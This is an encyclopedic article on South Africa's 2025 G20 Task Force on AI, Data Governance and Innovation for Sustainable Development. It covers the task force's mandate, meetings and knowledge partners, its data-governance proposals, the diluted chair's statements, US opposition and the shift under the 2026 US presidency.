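# The G20 Task Force on AI, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development (South Africa, 2025)

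## Origins and mandate of the task force

The G20 Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development was a temporary body of the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of large developed and developing economies. South Africa created it for its year as chair of the group, from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, and its Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) ran it. Officials first met as the task force in February 2025, and ministers concluded its work in Cape Town on 30 September. Before the task force existed, the G20 had discussed artificial intelligence mainly in a standing group on the digital economy. South Africa wanted a body that would treat AI and the data behind it as a development issue across all of the G20's work.

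### How the G20 works

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union (AU). Together they account for roughly 85% of world output and two-thirds of the world's population. The G20 has no permanent secretariat. Each year one member takes the presidency, sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and drafts the texts, with support from the previous and next presidencies. South Africa held the presidency after Indonesia, India and Brazil and before the United States, and was the first African country to do so.

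Officials do most of the G20's work, in two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks run the Finance Track. The leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, run the Sherpa Track, which covers most other subjects through working groups on areas such as health, trade and agriculture, including the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG). Each group meets several times a year and prepares a text for its ministers. The leaders draw on the ministers' texts for the declaration they adopt at the annual summit. The presidency, under the name G20 South Africa, published a concept note setting out its plans, with a calendar of 129 entries attached. By mid-May 2025, the foreign minister had already counted 51 meetings, according to *Media statement by Minister Ronald Lamola focussing on South Africa's G20 Presidency* (Lamola, 2025).

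The members decide by consensus, so a ministerial declaration needs every member's acceptance. Nothing they adopt has legal force, and a declaration binds governments politically at most. When members cannot agree, the presidency can issue a chair's statement or chair's summary on its own authority. South Africa had to do so in February 2025, when finance ministers failed to agree on a joint text at their first meeting under its presidency. G20 South Africa's *Chair's Summary 1st Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2025) opens with "A consensus for a communique was not reached".

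The G20 ministerial declaration of 13 September 2024, which digital ministers agreed in Maceió, Brazil, begins "We, the G20 Ministers". The task force ended its work with the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), in which the subject of most sentences is instead "the meeting". A few sentences still use "we", including one on access to computing power in Africa, but they represent only South Africa's position. Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town policy institute that worked closely with the presidency on the task force, attributed the outcome to a lack of support from "key G20 Member States". In *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025), it called the result "a collapsed compromise".

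### What earlier presidencies had agreed on AI

The G20's first common position on AI dates from Japan's presidency in 2019. Digital and trade ministers, meeting in Tsukuba that June, agreed a set of AI Principles modelled on those that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, had adopted a month earlier. Under the principles, people who build and use AI should be fair and accountable, make decisions transparently, and respect the rule of law, privacy, equality and labour rights. At the Osaka summit, the leaders welcomed the principles as "non-binding" and stated that responsible AI "can be a driving force to help advance the SDGs", the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of G20 texts by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation, includes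 the passage. The G20 had therefore linked AI to development six years before South Africa set up its task force on the subject.

The next few summits added little. In 2020 leaders took note of examples of national policies that applied the principles, and in 2021 they promised to pay attention to small firms and start-ups. In 2022 their paragraph on digital policy did not mention AI.

India brought the subject back in 2023 with a passage in the New Delhi Leaders' Declaration on "Harnessing AI Responsibly for Good and All". It added an emphasis on sharing AI's benefits to the Osaka text. Ministers restated the New Delhi consensus a year later as a commitment to unlock AI's potential, "share its benefits for all and mitigate its risks". The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks whether members keep their promises, gave the membership a compliance score of 100% on the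 New Delhi AI commitment, with South Africa and the United States both fully compliant. G20 governments are far apart on AI policy, so the perfect score probably reflects how easy the commitment was to keep more than any change it brought about.

Brazil's presidency in 2024 came closest to what South Africa would attempt. In Maceió the ministers noted "with concern" that AI might widen digital divides "within and between countries". The remedies they named were training, joint research, voluntary transfer of technology, and better access to data and computing power for developing countries. They also welcomed a document on the "enabling resources" countries need to develop and use AI, prepared by Brazil with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The concept note describes this document as an annex to the ministers' declaration. The leaders met in Rio de Janeiro in November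 2024. A year later in Johannesburg, they recalled the commitments of both New Delhi and Rio in the AI section of their declaration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*.

South Africa kept much of this. The task force's closing statement reaffirms the 2019 principles and takes its central wording on regulation, "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly", word for word from the Maceió text. Both texts also welcome the same two 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions, one on trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one on international help with building AI capacity.

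The two presidencies treated data differently. The Maceió declaration covers data sharing under digital government, several pages from the section on AI. South Africa put data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, share and profit from data, into the title of its task force and described data in the concept note as "the foundation of AI systems". Civil society had been pushing for this emphasis. The concept note cites the São Luís Declaration of 2024, a joint text by the G20's official forums for think tanks, women's groups, trade unions and civil society. According to Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, its recommendations included a common G20 position on data governance.

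South Africa also wanted practical results. Earlier presidencies had mostly produced principles, collections of examples, reports and toolkits. In the concept note, South Africa argued that AI policy was moving on from principles "to concrete actions, policy implementation, and capacity building". It tied its plans to the AU's existing Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

### The mandate

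South Africa's G20 work on AI did not require a new body, and at first the country did not announce one. When ministers in Maceió welcomed South Africa's plans for 2025, those plans covered AI, digital public infrastructure, small businesses and connectivity. All four went to the existing working group, whose issue note, G20 South Africa's *Digital Economy Working Group*, lists AI as the fourth priority. South Africa later added the task force alongside that group.

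The task force was one of three that South Africa proposed. The first was on inclusive growth, industrialisation, employment and inequality, and the second was on food security. All three were "time-bound" and were meant to bring the Sherpa and Finance Tracks together on subjects that the G20 normally divides between them. The case for such a body on AI is fairly intuitive, because labour ministries discuss AI's effect on jobs, education ministries its use in schools and trade ministries the flow of data, and no one is responsible for the whole. The concept note also identifies unequal access to AI as a problem, which supplied the political argument for the task force.

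South Africa set the task force four deliverables:

- An "AI for Africa" initiative would speed up the AU strategy by filling gaps in talent, computing infrastructure and policy. G20 members and companies would contribute voluntarily, in money or in kind, with backing from UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank.
- A Technology Policy Assistance Facility would help governments, in the G20 and in the global South more widely, to write AI strategies, policies and laws.
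- Two high-level workshops would follow: a dialogue on data governance, and a demonstration of ethical uses of AI for development that would lead to a report on best practices.
- A high-level statement would gather what the working groups had concluded about AI in their own fields, among them employment, education, culture, agriculture, trade and finance.

The last item, a high-level statement, needed every member's agreement because it was supposed to "commit the G20" to developing and spreading ethical, accessible and resource-efficient AI. By contrast, South Africa could start an initiative, a facility or a workshop with a UN agency and any members that wanted to join. The concept note uses "high-level statement" in one sentence and "declaration" in the next, whereas for the growth task force South Africa plainly asked for a joint ministerial declaration.

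At the first meeting, South Africa expanded the plan from two workshops to three, the third on AI in science, and added AI training for African women and an AI for Africa conference. The task force's separate concept note, summarised by Harmse (2025) in *G20 Task Force Three*, includes the same additions.

South African officials also came to describe a role for the task force that went well beyond collecting results at the end of the year. By June, Deputy Communications Minister Gungubele was calling it "the nerve centre for monitoring and shaping how AI is addressed" in every G20 working group. In the same speech, *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*, he asked for "uniformity in language" on AI across all G20 texts and for a map of the sectors that AI affects most. Its means were modest, though. The task force was to "coordinate, track, and advise", with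 no authority over groups that negotiate their own texts, and the only working-group project Gungubele gave as an example was a tourism hackathon.

### The meetings

South Africa moved nearly all of the dates in its original calendar.

| Meeting | Planned | Held |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13–14 February, online | 25–26 February, online |
| Second | 11–12 April, Gqeberha | Week of 7–11 April, Gqeberha |
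| Third | 13–14 June, Hoedspruit, Limpopo | June, Limpopo; probably Polokwane, in the week of 9 June |
| Fourth | 17–19 September, Cape Town | 25–26 September, Cape Town (as announced) |
| Ministerial | Not in the calendar | 30 September, Cape Town |

Alfred Mashishi, a deputy director-general at the DCDT, chaired the first meeting. According to the summary that CAIDP posted, all G20 members welcomed the initiative. The second meeting, in Gqeberha, opened with the task force's terms of reference, which were still unsettled. Delegates received the proposed scope and objectives well "in principle". They then discussed the data governance dialogue, a workshop on AI skills for public officials and the AI for Africa initiative, which several countries offered to support.

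These accounts have the warm tone of a host's summary. Months later, in July, Research ICT Africa's *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* (2025) was more guarded, describing "pressure points" in the digital negotiations, above all over the regulation of advanced technologies. It discusses the DEWG rather than the task force, but the two bodies met back to back and the same department ran both.

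That pairing also helps to date the Limpopo meeting. South Africa had planned to hold both bodies' June sessions in Hoedspruit, with the task force following the working group. The working group opened on 9 June, a day ahead of plan (Onyeagoro, 2025, *Minister Malatsi Sets Bold Digital Agenda at G20 Working Group Meeting*). Research ICT Africa, which took part, places that month's digital meetings in Polokwane, the provincial capital. If the task force kept to the planned order, it met in Polokwane towards the end of that week.

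The AI task force's ministerial meeting was a late addition. South Africa's original calendar gave the growth task force a ministerial session but the AI task force only a fourth meeting of officials. The programme in The Citizen's *SA to host G20 meetings on digital economy, AI and innovation* (2025) scheduled the AI ministers' meeting from nine until noon on 30 September, the day after the digital economy ministers met. The AI for Africa conference would begin that afternoon, almost four weeks later than the 3 to 5 September dates South Africa (2025) had given in a June paper for the ITU's governing council. Japan's economy ministry (METI) confirmed afterwards in *G20 Digital Economy Ministers' Meeting and AI Task Force Ministers' Meeting Held* (2025) that both ministerial meetings had taken place on the revised dates.

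### The departments and the knowledge partners

Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, led the task force politically, and Mondli Gungubele, the deputy minister, opened the sessions in Gqeberha and Limpopo. The departments of Science, Technology and Innovation and of International Relations and Cooperation shared the work. In Gqeberha, Gungubele presented the three departments as complementary (*G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation for Sustainable Development*). The finance ministry was not among them, which is odd because the task force's stated purpose included joining the Finance Track to the rest. Treasury officials may still have attended, but the task force's leadership came entirely from the Sherpa side.

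Much of the drafting was done by "knowledge partners", outside organisations that a presidency asks for research, policy recommendations, toolkits and workshops. Brazil had thanked three in Maceió: the ITU, the OECD and UNESCO. South Africa thanked nine for their work on the task force: those three, the ILO, the UN Development Programme, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the African Development Bank, Research ICT Africa and the University of Pretoria. The list does not include the World Bank, which South Africa had named as a backer of AI for Africa.

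UNESCO did the largest share of the work. It set up the policy assistance facility and wrote a toolkit on data governance and a brief on digital skills in the public sector. The AU, the UN digital office and Research ICT Africa wrote the paper on data governance priorities that accompanied the closing statement. Outside the official track, Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa co-chaired the digital task force of the Think20, the G20's forum for research institutes. The institute's published criticism of the outcome therefore comes from a participant that was well informed about the negotiations and disappointed by how proposals it had helped to write had fared.

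## AI governance as a development question

G20 South Africa's *Concept Note and Calendar* sets out the argument for the task force in about three pages. South Africa treated AI governance mainly as a matter of who can build the technology, who supplies its raw materials and who earns money from it, with AI safety as one concern among several.

### From unequal access to shared rules on data

South Africa began with the people who have no internet access. It put their number at 2.9 billion, about a third of the world's population, using a 2021 ITU estimate. Communications minister Malatsi still gave that figure in April 2025, in *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*. In September, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025) gave a lower figure of about 2.6 billion, or 30%. That figure is for 2023, according to SAnews' *South Africa advocates for a digitally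 inclusive future through its G20 Presidency*, and the ITU has since given 2.2 billion in a speech to the G20.

The gap in basic access was therefore shrinking, although South Africa described the digital divide in the global South as more pronounced than ever. Malatsi said that most people who are offline already live within range of mobile broadband but lack affordable data, devices or skills. Training an AI model takes computing power as well as a connection, and *South Africa sets its ambitious G20 agenda for digital public infrastructure and AI* (Opp and Massally, 2025) reports that only 5% of African talent has adequate access to it. Opp and Massally work for the UN Development Programme, one of the presidency's knowledge partners.

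South Africa warned that even where people have internet access, the global South could end up supplying data and cheap, unskilled digital labour while importing the finished products. Developing countries have long made the same complaint about exporting ore and buying back machinery. South Africa also listed the obstacles these countries face in AI, including poor infrastructure, scarce skills, concentrated markets and a lack of regulation.

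The task force concluded that developing countries need help to build their own capacity and that the world needs shared principles on data. Most of the planned deliverables were meant to help build that capacity. South Africa wanted to move away from an "individualistic, exploitative model of data ownership" and towards "collaboration, community control and the equitable distribution of data's value".

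The argument is coherent but thinly supported. South Africa gave no figure or example for the claim about data extraction. The remedy also has conflicting aims, because wide sharing makes data useful to more people, while community control lets someone refuse access or charge for it.

### Who gains from a language dataset

Data is central to this argument because it is the one input to AI that poor countries already have. The chips and capital are mostly elsewhere, but nobody can build a good speech recogniser for isiXhosa without recordings of people speaking the language.

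*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu et al., 2025) describes how one such dataset was made. The language has about 8 million native speakers in South Africa, but only about 61 hours of recorded speech were publicly available. Lelapa AI, an African AI lab, and Way With Words, a transcription company, recruited eight native speakers, who recorded ten hours of themselves reading articles from a government magazine. The speakers received what the team calls a fair rate. Adapting an existing speech recognition model with the recordings lowered its word error rate from 35.6% to 31%.

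Researchers anywhere can use the dataset for free. A company that wants to build a product with it needs a separate licence and has to pay, unless it is headquartered in Africa or its largest shareholding is African. All fees must fund more speech recordings. The eight speakers get no share, although new recordings would bring new paid work. Companies apply to the "data partner" for commercial access, not to any body of isiXhosa speakers, so control is less communal than the team's wording suggests.

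The fees may raise little money. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvesting them could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year, but they assume monthly revenue that starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. If each new hour costs as much as each of the first ten did, a year's revenue would pay for fewer than two more hours.

In a Kenyan project, people who helped create a speech dataset in Dholuo, a language with about 5 million speakers, took part in workshops on how to share it and chose the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). Users in developing countries get the data on ordinary open terms, while users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider specifies, such as money, computing access or training. According to *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), the licence's designers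 rejected a standard open licence because it gives a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational the same rights, even though the multinational has the computing power to bring a product to market first, possibly before any local firm can compete.

The Mozilla Foundation commissioned Tarkowski's report, and Mozilla projects supported the licence, but the report openly discusses the licence's weaknesses. NOODL covers only one dataset so far, and it is unclear what a community could do if a company broke the terms. Chinese companies are exempt from the extra obligations because the World Bank does not class China as high-income. The word "community" is also problematic, because the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank that studied African language-data projects, found communities with "distinct, often conflicting, interests and concerns".

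Both datasets show that South Africa's idea can work on a small scale, through private licences. The G20 would have had to turn it into a principle that governments with very different interests could accept.

### What survived in the chair's statement

The task force's closing text of 30 September follows only part of the concept note, even though South Africa issued the text on its own authority. Four of the six barriers that South Africa had listed remain in some form.

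| Barrier in the concept note | Chair's statement |
|---|---|
| Unequal access to digital infrastructure | Kept, with a promise to promote access to computing power in Africa |
| Market concentration | Absent; the nearest wording is a "level-playing field" for researchers and small firms |
| Scarce AI skills | Kept, as training and as digital skills for civil servants |
| AI's effect on employment | Absent |
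| Limited research and institutional capacity | Kept, as cooperation on research, computing and datasets |
| Gaps in data and AI governance | Kept, with support for policymaking |

The working group's statement, which South Africa attached as an annex, does not fill the two gaps. It notes that 1.2 billion young people will reach working age in the coming decade while economies create only 420 million jobs, but it uses these figures to argue for supporting small businesses and does not discuss the work that AI might replace. Governments can lower the surviving barriers with training, money and advice, but the missing ones raise harder questions about how much power large companies should have and who should bear the cost of automation.

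The G20 text retains part of the original idea about data. It calls for "fair remuneration" and respect for "local ownership" in access to local-language datasets, and describes data governance as key to "consent and compensation for rights holders". It also encourages technology companies to contribute to national AI projects "where they extract data value". However, it does not mention community control or the need to leave behind an exploitative model. It refers instead to intellectual property, sharing on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms" and "data free flow with trust", the principle that data should cross borders freely where privacy, security and other legal protections are assured.

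The difference would matter to the eight isiXhosa speakers, because a rule that compensates rights holders protects whoever owns the recordings, and people who record their voices for a dataset may own none of it. The free flow of data is easier to reconcile with South Africa's original aim. Neither of the African licences stops data from crossing a border, and the African Union's data policy framework seeks both a free and secure flow of data across the continent and a fair sharing of the benefits. But free flow alone does not ensure that the benefits are shared fairly.

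Much of the change probably happened in negotiation. Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025) reports that members of the working group preferred wording from earlier presidencies and diluted passages the institute had helped to shape on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of the Global South. It adds that there was no opportunity to restore the stronger language by the time the text became a chair's statement. The task force's statement shares whole passages with the working group's, so it was probably diluted in a similar way.

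The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, praised the chair's statement in its remarks to the ministerial meeting for recognising the need for "equal participation of all nations" in shaping AI. The published statement says "meaningful participation", so the South Centre may have been working from an earlier draft.

### Sovereignty, the UN and the value chain

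The organisations that supported South Africa's agenda wanted different things from it. The African Union wanted sovereignty, which Haddadi, the deputy chairperson of the AU Commission, defined in *Keynote Statement* as "agency". Haddadi told the AI for Africa meeting on 30 September that Africa should build its own computing power, protect its data "as a strategic asset" and turn its knowledge into African-owned intellectual property. Africa would still seek foreign partners, but "from a position of strength". Haddadi also complained that the global debate had for too long framed AI in terms of "displacement and inequality". The AU's emphasis therefore differed from the concept note's, at least on employment.

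The South Centre cared more about where countries make the rules. It wanted the United Nations to keep "a central role in shaping AI governance", because developing countries have seats there and most have none in the G20. The chair's statement recalls the UN's Global Digital Compact but does not give the UN that role. The South Centre was satisfied with the recognition that countries are entitled to regulate AI, which it considered essential for fairness and accountability.

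Research ICT Africa proposed the broadest scope for AI governance. It wanted the G20 to examine risks along the whole AI value chain, from exploited labour in the mines that produce minerals for hardware to data labelling, content moderation and data centres' use of energy and water. It attributed AI's rapid and largely unregulated development to "a handful of corporations in only two countries". The final statements contain very little of this. The working group's statement encourages efforts to reduce AI's environmental impact, but neither covers the miners, labellers or moderators.

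### The case for open flows and lighter rules

The United States has made the fullest case against this approach. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accepted much of South Africa's diagnosis. He told delegates in New Delhi that developing countries are falling behind and lack both finance and technical skills (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). But he thought they should adopt the best available technology quickly, because no country can build every layer of AI by itself and one that tries will fall further behind while trying. In his view, heavy rules make matters worse because they protect established companies and cut developing countries off from the AI economy. He argued that governance "must be local", with regulation by sector and no global regime.

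A later G20 text, issued by ministers in Chapel Hill under the US presidency in 2026, applies similar reasoning to data. It lists "unnecessary data localization mandates", rules that force companies to keep data inside a country, among the market barriers that can hold back innovation and investment. This argument has some force for small economies, because a start-up in a country with few data centres may have to send its data abroad to train a model. A localisation rule meant to protect that start-up could put it out of business.

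The case also suits American companies. Kratsios was promoting a programme to export US technology, and noted that more than three-quarters of the billion people on leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Faster adoption would give the isiXhosa speakers better tools, but it would not determine who gets paid for their recordings. The South African and American positions overlap on national authority. South Africa's text affirms that jurisdictions may regulate AI, and the Chapel Hill ministers want to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing it. The South Centre thinks this freedom makes stronger national rules possible, while Washington sees it as a reason to reject global ones.

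### Which risks the documents cover

In the concept note, South Africa named as risks privacy breaches, algorithmic bias, unrepresentative data, disinformation, hate speech, racial and gender violence, and worsening inequality. The two September statements add deepfakes. The working group's statement also includes fraud, identity theft and sexual images made without consent, and contains a commitment to human oversight of AI. None of the three documents discusses loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, or catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to develop biological weapons.

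There is a serious argument for these priorities. The Global Center on AI Governance, an African research institute, warned the UN that AI might come to benefit "a handful of powerful states, actors, and private interests". Its *Submission to the UN call for written input* described Africa as facing severe risks of exclusion, both from the technology and from decisions about it. These harms are already visible, and African governments can address them through education, procurement and data policy. They have far less influence over the laboratories that build the most advanced models. A G20 presidency lasts only a year, and South Africa could reasonably spend it on problems that richer members were unlikely to put first.

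Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a similar global shift from "AI safety" towards adoption and development. The United States disagreed with South Africa about equity and global rules, but it also had little interest in what Kratsios called "speculative risks".

The best argument against the omission comes from people who share South Africa's aims. *From digital dependence to digital sovereignty*, a commentary from Think20 (T20) South Africa, endorses most of the development agenda but raises concerns about agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own initiative. Such systems make it harder to assign responsibility, ensure safety or enforce local laws, especially where regulators are still building capacity. The commentary calls for policies that treat safety as urgently as patents and performance. It does not discuss catastrophe, but its reasoning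 also applies there. A country that imports its AI and has a weak regulator would be poorly placed to contain a dangerous failure that began elsewhere, so concern about exclusion is also a reason to take loss of control seriously.

That concern has since become more pressing. Outlook Business' *The US has urged G20 nations to avoid introducing new AI regulations* reports that a UN panel has warned of AI advancing faster than science and policy can follow, and that recent incidents involving AI agents have drawn more scrutiny. The task force's statement mentions agentic AI once, in describing a UNESCO toolkit on data governance.

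## Work with the Digital Economy Working Group and the opposition of the United States

The task force and the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG) both prepared texts on AI in 2025, under the same South African department. By the end of September they had produced overlapping documents, which were both issued as chair's statements instead of ministerial declarations. In the working group's case, this was because of a refusal by the United States.

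### How the two bodies divided the work

AI was the last of the working group's four priorities. In the group's issue note, South Africa's G20 presidency planned five pieces of work on AI: a workshop on AI and inequality, a toolkit for reducing AI-related inequalities, guidelines on access to data for small firms and researchers, a workshop on deepfakes, and a review of international experience to identify what national AI strategies and rules should contain. The presidency delivered the first four. The fifth does not appear in the group's closing statement, but it closely resembles the policy assistance facility assigned to the task force and probably moved to that body.

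The task force covered more subjects than the Digital Economy Working Group but had less power, because it could only advise the other working groups. Gungubele promised in June that no AI question in tourism, health, education or climate would "fall through the cracks". Keeping that promise would have distinguished the task force from the Digital Economy Working Group, which negotiated only its own text.

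In practice, the division between the task force and the working group was hard to see. Malatsi opened both bodies' April meetings with a single speech, which he organised around the working group's four priorities. The working group's last meeting ran from 22 to 25 September, and the task force's was due to start on the 25th. South Africa thanked nine outside organisations for helping the task force, and eight of them are also among the fifteen named in the working group's statement. The ninth, the International Labour Organization, appears only in the thanks for the task force, although the task force's statement contains nothing on employment.

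The two statements also overlap. The task force's statement includes the working group's as its first annex and presents its own contents as "additional key themes", but some of these themes already appear in the working group's statement. The passage on deepfakes is nearly identical in both, though the task force's version changes "the G20 members" who took part in a workshop to "some G20 members".

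| Subject | Working group, 29 September | Task force, 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Risk-based and human-centric approaches | Same sentence, plus each jurisdiction's right to regulate AI |
| Deepfakes | Detection, labelling and digital literacy | Almost the same passage |
| Bias and human oversight | A commitment to both, with auditing tools | Only in the annexed text |
| Data | Access for small firms and researchers | Adds consent and compensation for rights holders |
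| Languages | Support for local-language models | Adds local ownership and fair pay |
| Public services | AI's potential to improve them | Adds digital skills for civil servants |
| Practical help | Toolkit on AI and inequality | AI for Africa and the policy assistance facility |

The task force's main additions were therefore two projects and some more specific terms for sharing data. Its statement shows no sign of the coordinating role. According to the concept note, a text would gather the working groups' conclusions on AI, but the published statement mentions only the DEWG. It also lacks the map of affected sectors that Gungubele had called an immediate responsibility. Officials may have coordinated extensively in meetings, but the final document makes the task force look like an extension of the DEWG.

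South Africa could probably have put AI for Africa and the UNESCO facility into the working group's text. The best argument for a separate task force is that it gave data governance and Africa more attention than they would have received as sub-points of a fourth priority.

### The September negotiations

Research ICT Africa, which took part as a knowledge partner, published a first-hand account of how the members negotiated the working group's text. The account does not cover the negotiations over the task force's text.

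On 22 September, delegates in Cape Town began going through a draft ministerial declaration paragraph by paragraph. The United States did not attend in person. In a virtual statement at the start, it said that it disagreed with substantial portions of the text and saw little value in negotiating it line by line, and it recommended that South Africa issue the document as a chair's statement. The other delegations continued for four days. Some wanted wording that matched their domestic policies and others pushed broader political positions, but by the end everyone present had accepted a text. Research ICT Africa compared it to a camel, after the saying that a camel is a horse designed by a committee, and meant this partly as praise because camels can survive conditions that horses cannot.

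The ministers met four days later, on 29 September, and a US representative "effectively vetoed" the agreed text, in the institute's words. South Africa then issued it as a chair's statement, the outcome the United States had proposed a week earlier.

The published version still shows signs of the negotiations. Its list of annexes includes a stray drafting comment from the European Union about a numbering mismatch, and its last paragraph looks forward to the American G20 presidency in 2026.

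Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* contrasts the result with "a binding commitment for the G20 as a whole". This overstates the loss, which was political rather than legal. Governments and later presidencies can quote a declaration, but not a chair's statement, as something every member accepted. South Africa used the 2024 Maceió text in this way. The chair's statement could not be used like that, even though every delegation in the room had agreed to its wording.

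Members had also diluted the draft to reach that agreement, as Research ICT Africa complained, and comparing the group's first and last documents suggests what they removed. The issue note called the priority "Equitable, inclusive and just artificial intelligence". The heading in September was "Equitable, Inclusive, Trustworthy and Sustainable" AI "for Good and for All", which drops "just" and echoes India's phrase from 2023. "Data justice" and human rights impact assessments appear in the issue note but not in the statement. However, the issue note was not a draft of the declaration, so some of these ideas may have been dropped before the talks began.

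South Africa ended up with a compromise text and no consensus. If it had taken the American suggestion on 22 September, it could have published a stronger draft with the same status. But negotiating was reasonable at the time, because the United States might still have relented. The other governments' acceptance may also have made it easier to include AI in the leaders' declaration in November.

There is much less evidence about the task force's own text of 30 September. The statement does not name an objector, and no public account seems to either. The South Centre already called it "the Chair's Statement" in its remarks to ministers that day, so South Africa had apparently chosen that form before or during the meeting. The United States is the most likely objector, since the text annexes and repeats parts of a document that Washington had refused the day before. But Research ICT Africa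 wrote of missing support from "key G20 Member States", so other governments may have had reservations too.

### The American reasons

The United States opposed South Africa's G20 presidency before the task force had met. On 5 February 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would skip a G20 meeting in Johannesburg later that month. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Snubs G-20 Meeting Citing South Africa's Focus on Equality* (2025) quotes his post on X, in which he accused South Africa of expropriating private property and of using the G20 to promote "solidarity, equality, & sustainability". This was the presidency's official theme, and South Africa had also built its AI work around it. Rubio equated the theme with "DEI and climate change" (DEI refers to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes).

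In a State Department text published on 3 December, after the summit, Rubio contrasted "good faith disagreement" with "dishonesty or sabotage". He blamed President Cyril Ramaphosa's "radical ANC-led government" (ANC stands for African National Congress) and said South Africa could return once it had fixed its "broken system".

These complaints concerned South Africa and its agenda in general. The United States had also shown that it disliked international texts on AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the closing statement (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). A different host might therefore have met the same refusal.

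The two motives are hard to separate. The biggest change since Maceió was the new government in Washington. In September 2024, under President Biden, the United States accepted a G20 declaration with the same central sentence on AI regulation that South Africa used a year later.

### The Johannesburg summit

President Trump kept all US officials away from the leaders' summit on 22 and 23 November 2025. Semafor's *G20 summit ‘renews’ multilateralism commitment in face of US boycott* (2025) says he did so because of disputed claims that South Africa persecutes its white minority, and because he opposed its agenda on clean energy, debt and climate adaptation. None of the disputes that led to the boycott concerned AI.

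The United States also tried to prevent a declaration. It warned that it would block any deal presented as a consensus, according to allAfrica's *World Backs South Africa As G20 Deal Passes Without the Usa* (2025). Envoys agreed on a draft without the Americans on 21 November, and the leaders adopted it the next day, at the start of the summit. The Trump administration called it "shameful" that South Africa had gone ahead. Ramaphosa's spokesman replied that the text "can't be renegotiated", Arab News reported, and the White House accused South Africa of weaponising its G20 leadership.

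Argentina also opposed the declaration. allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025) does not give Argentina's reason, and nothing suggests that the country objected to the AI paragraphs. With the United States absent and Argentina opposed, at most 19 of the 21 members supported the text.

The American complaint about procedure deserves to be taken seriously, because South Africa had handled a similar objection differently in September. All the delegations in the negotiating room had agreed on that text, but the United States objected and it became a chair's statement. When the United States objected again in November, South Africa issued a Leaders' Declaration. The difference was that a US representative had come to the September ministerial to refuse, whereas nobody represented the United States at the November summit. Foreign minister Ronald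 Lamola argued that the absence of an invited member could not paralyse the G20, and that "those of us who are here" had decided (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

The G20 has no charter that settles the question. The declaration is more accurately described as an agreement among most of the members than as a consensus of the G20, because the United States had made its opposition known in advance and nobody could treat its absence as consent. Lamola's reading is attractive because it prevents any one government from blocking the group by not attending.

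The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, saw the text as a sign of "growing alignment" among major economies on treating AI and data more as means of inclusive development and less as instruments of geopolitical competition. The governments' behaviour the following year suggests that the alignment was weaker than the think tank thought.

Ramaphosa had talked of handing the G20 presidency to an "empty chair". Officials instead gave the instruments of the presidency to a US embassy official at the foreign ministry's headquarters, according to the South African G20 Presidency's *President Cyril Ramaphosa Notes US statement on South Africa’s G20 Participation* (2025). Within days, Trump announced that South Africa would not take part in the 2026 meetings.

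### AI under the US presidency

The task force was time-bound and ended with South Africa's G20 presidency, and the main G20 texts on AI from 2026 contain no sign of a successor. Rubio promised a "new G20", and the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, expected Washington to narrow the agenda and invite fewer guests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the G20 had become "the G100", after 42 countries sent delegations to Johannesburg.

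AI stayed on the agenda but moved to an Innovation Ministerial, which the Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. The guest list included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, with Elon Musk joining by video. Before the meeting, a White House official said that the United States would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety.

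The ministers did not rule out new institutions. They called on members to make their own policies while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), they favoured applying existing sector rules where appropriate, writing new ones only to fill gaps, and considering the cost of delayed adoption when weighing regulation. A government that wants an international AI body can accept this wording, although the wording does not support creating one.

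Some language from Cape Town and earlier meetings survived. The G20 ministers' statement includes "data free flow with trust", risk-based approaches and "human-centric" innovation, and it acknowledges earlier G20 work on AI, "including the G20 AI Principles" of 2019. But neither the statement nor its two companion texts mentions the task force, AI for Africa or the UNESCO facility. They also omit Africa, human rights, digital divides and the Sustainable Development Goals. South Africa's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI was shortened to "secure and trustworthy". Developing countries are named once, in a sentence about helping them develop and run intellectual property systems. These omissions suggest that the United States disliked the substance of South Africa's approach as well as the host.

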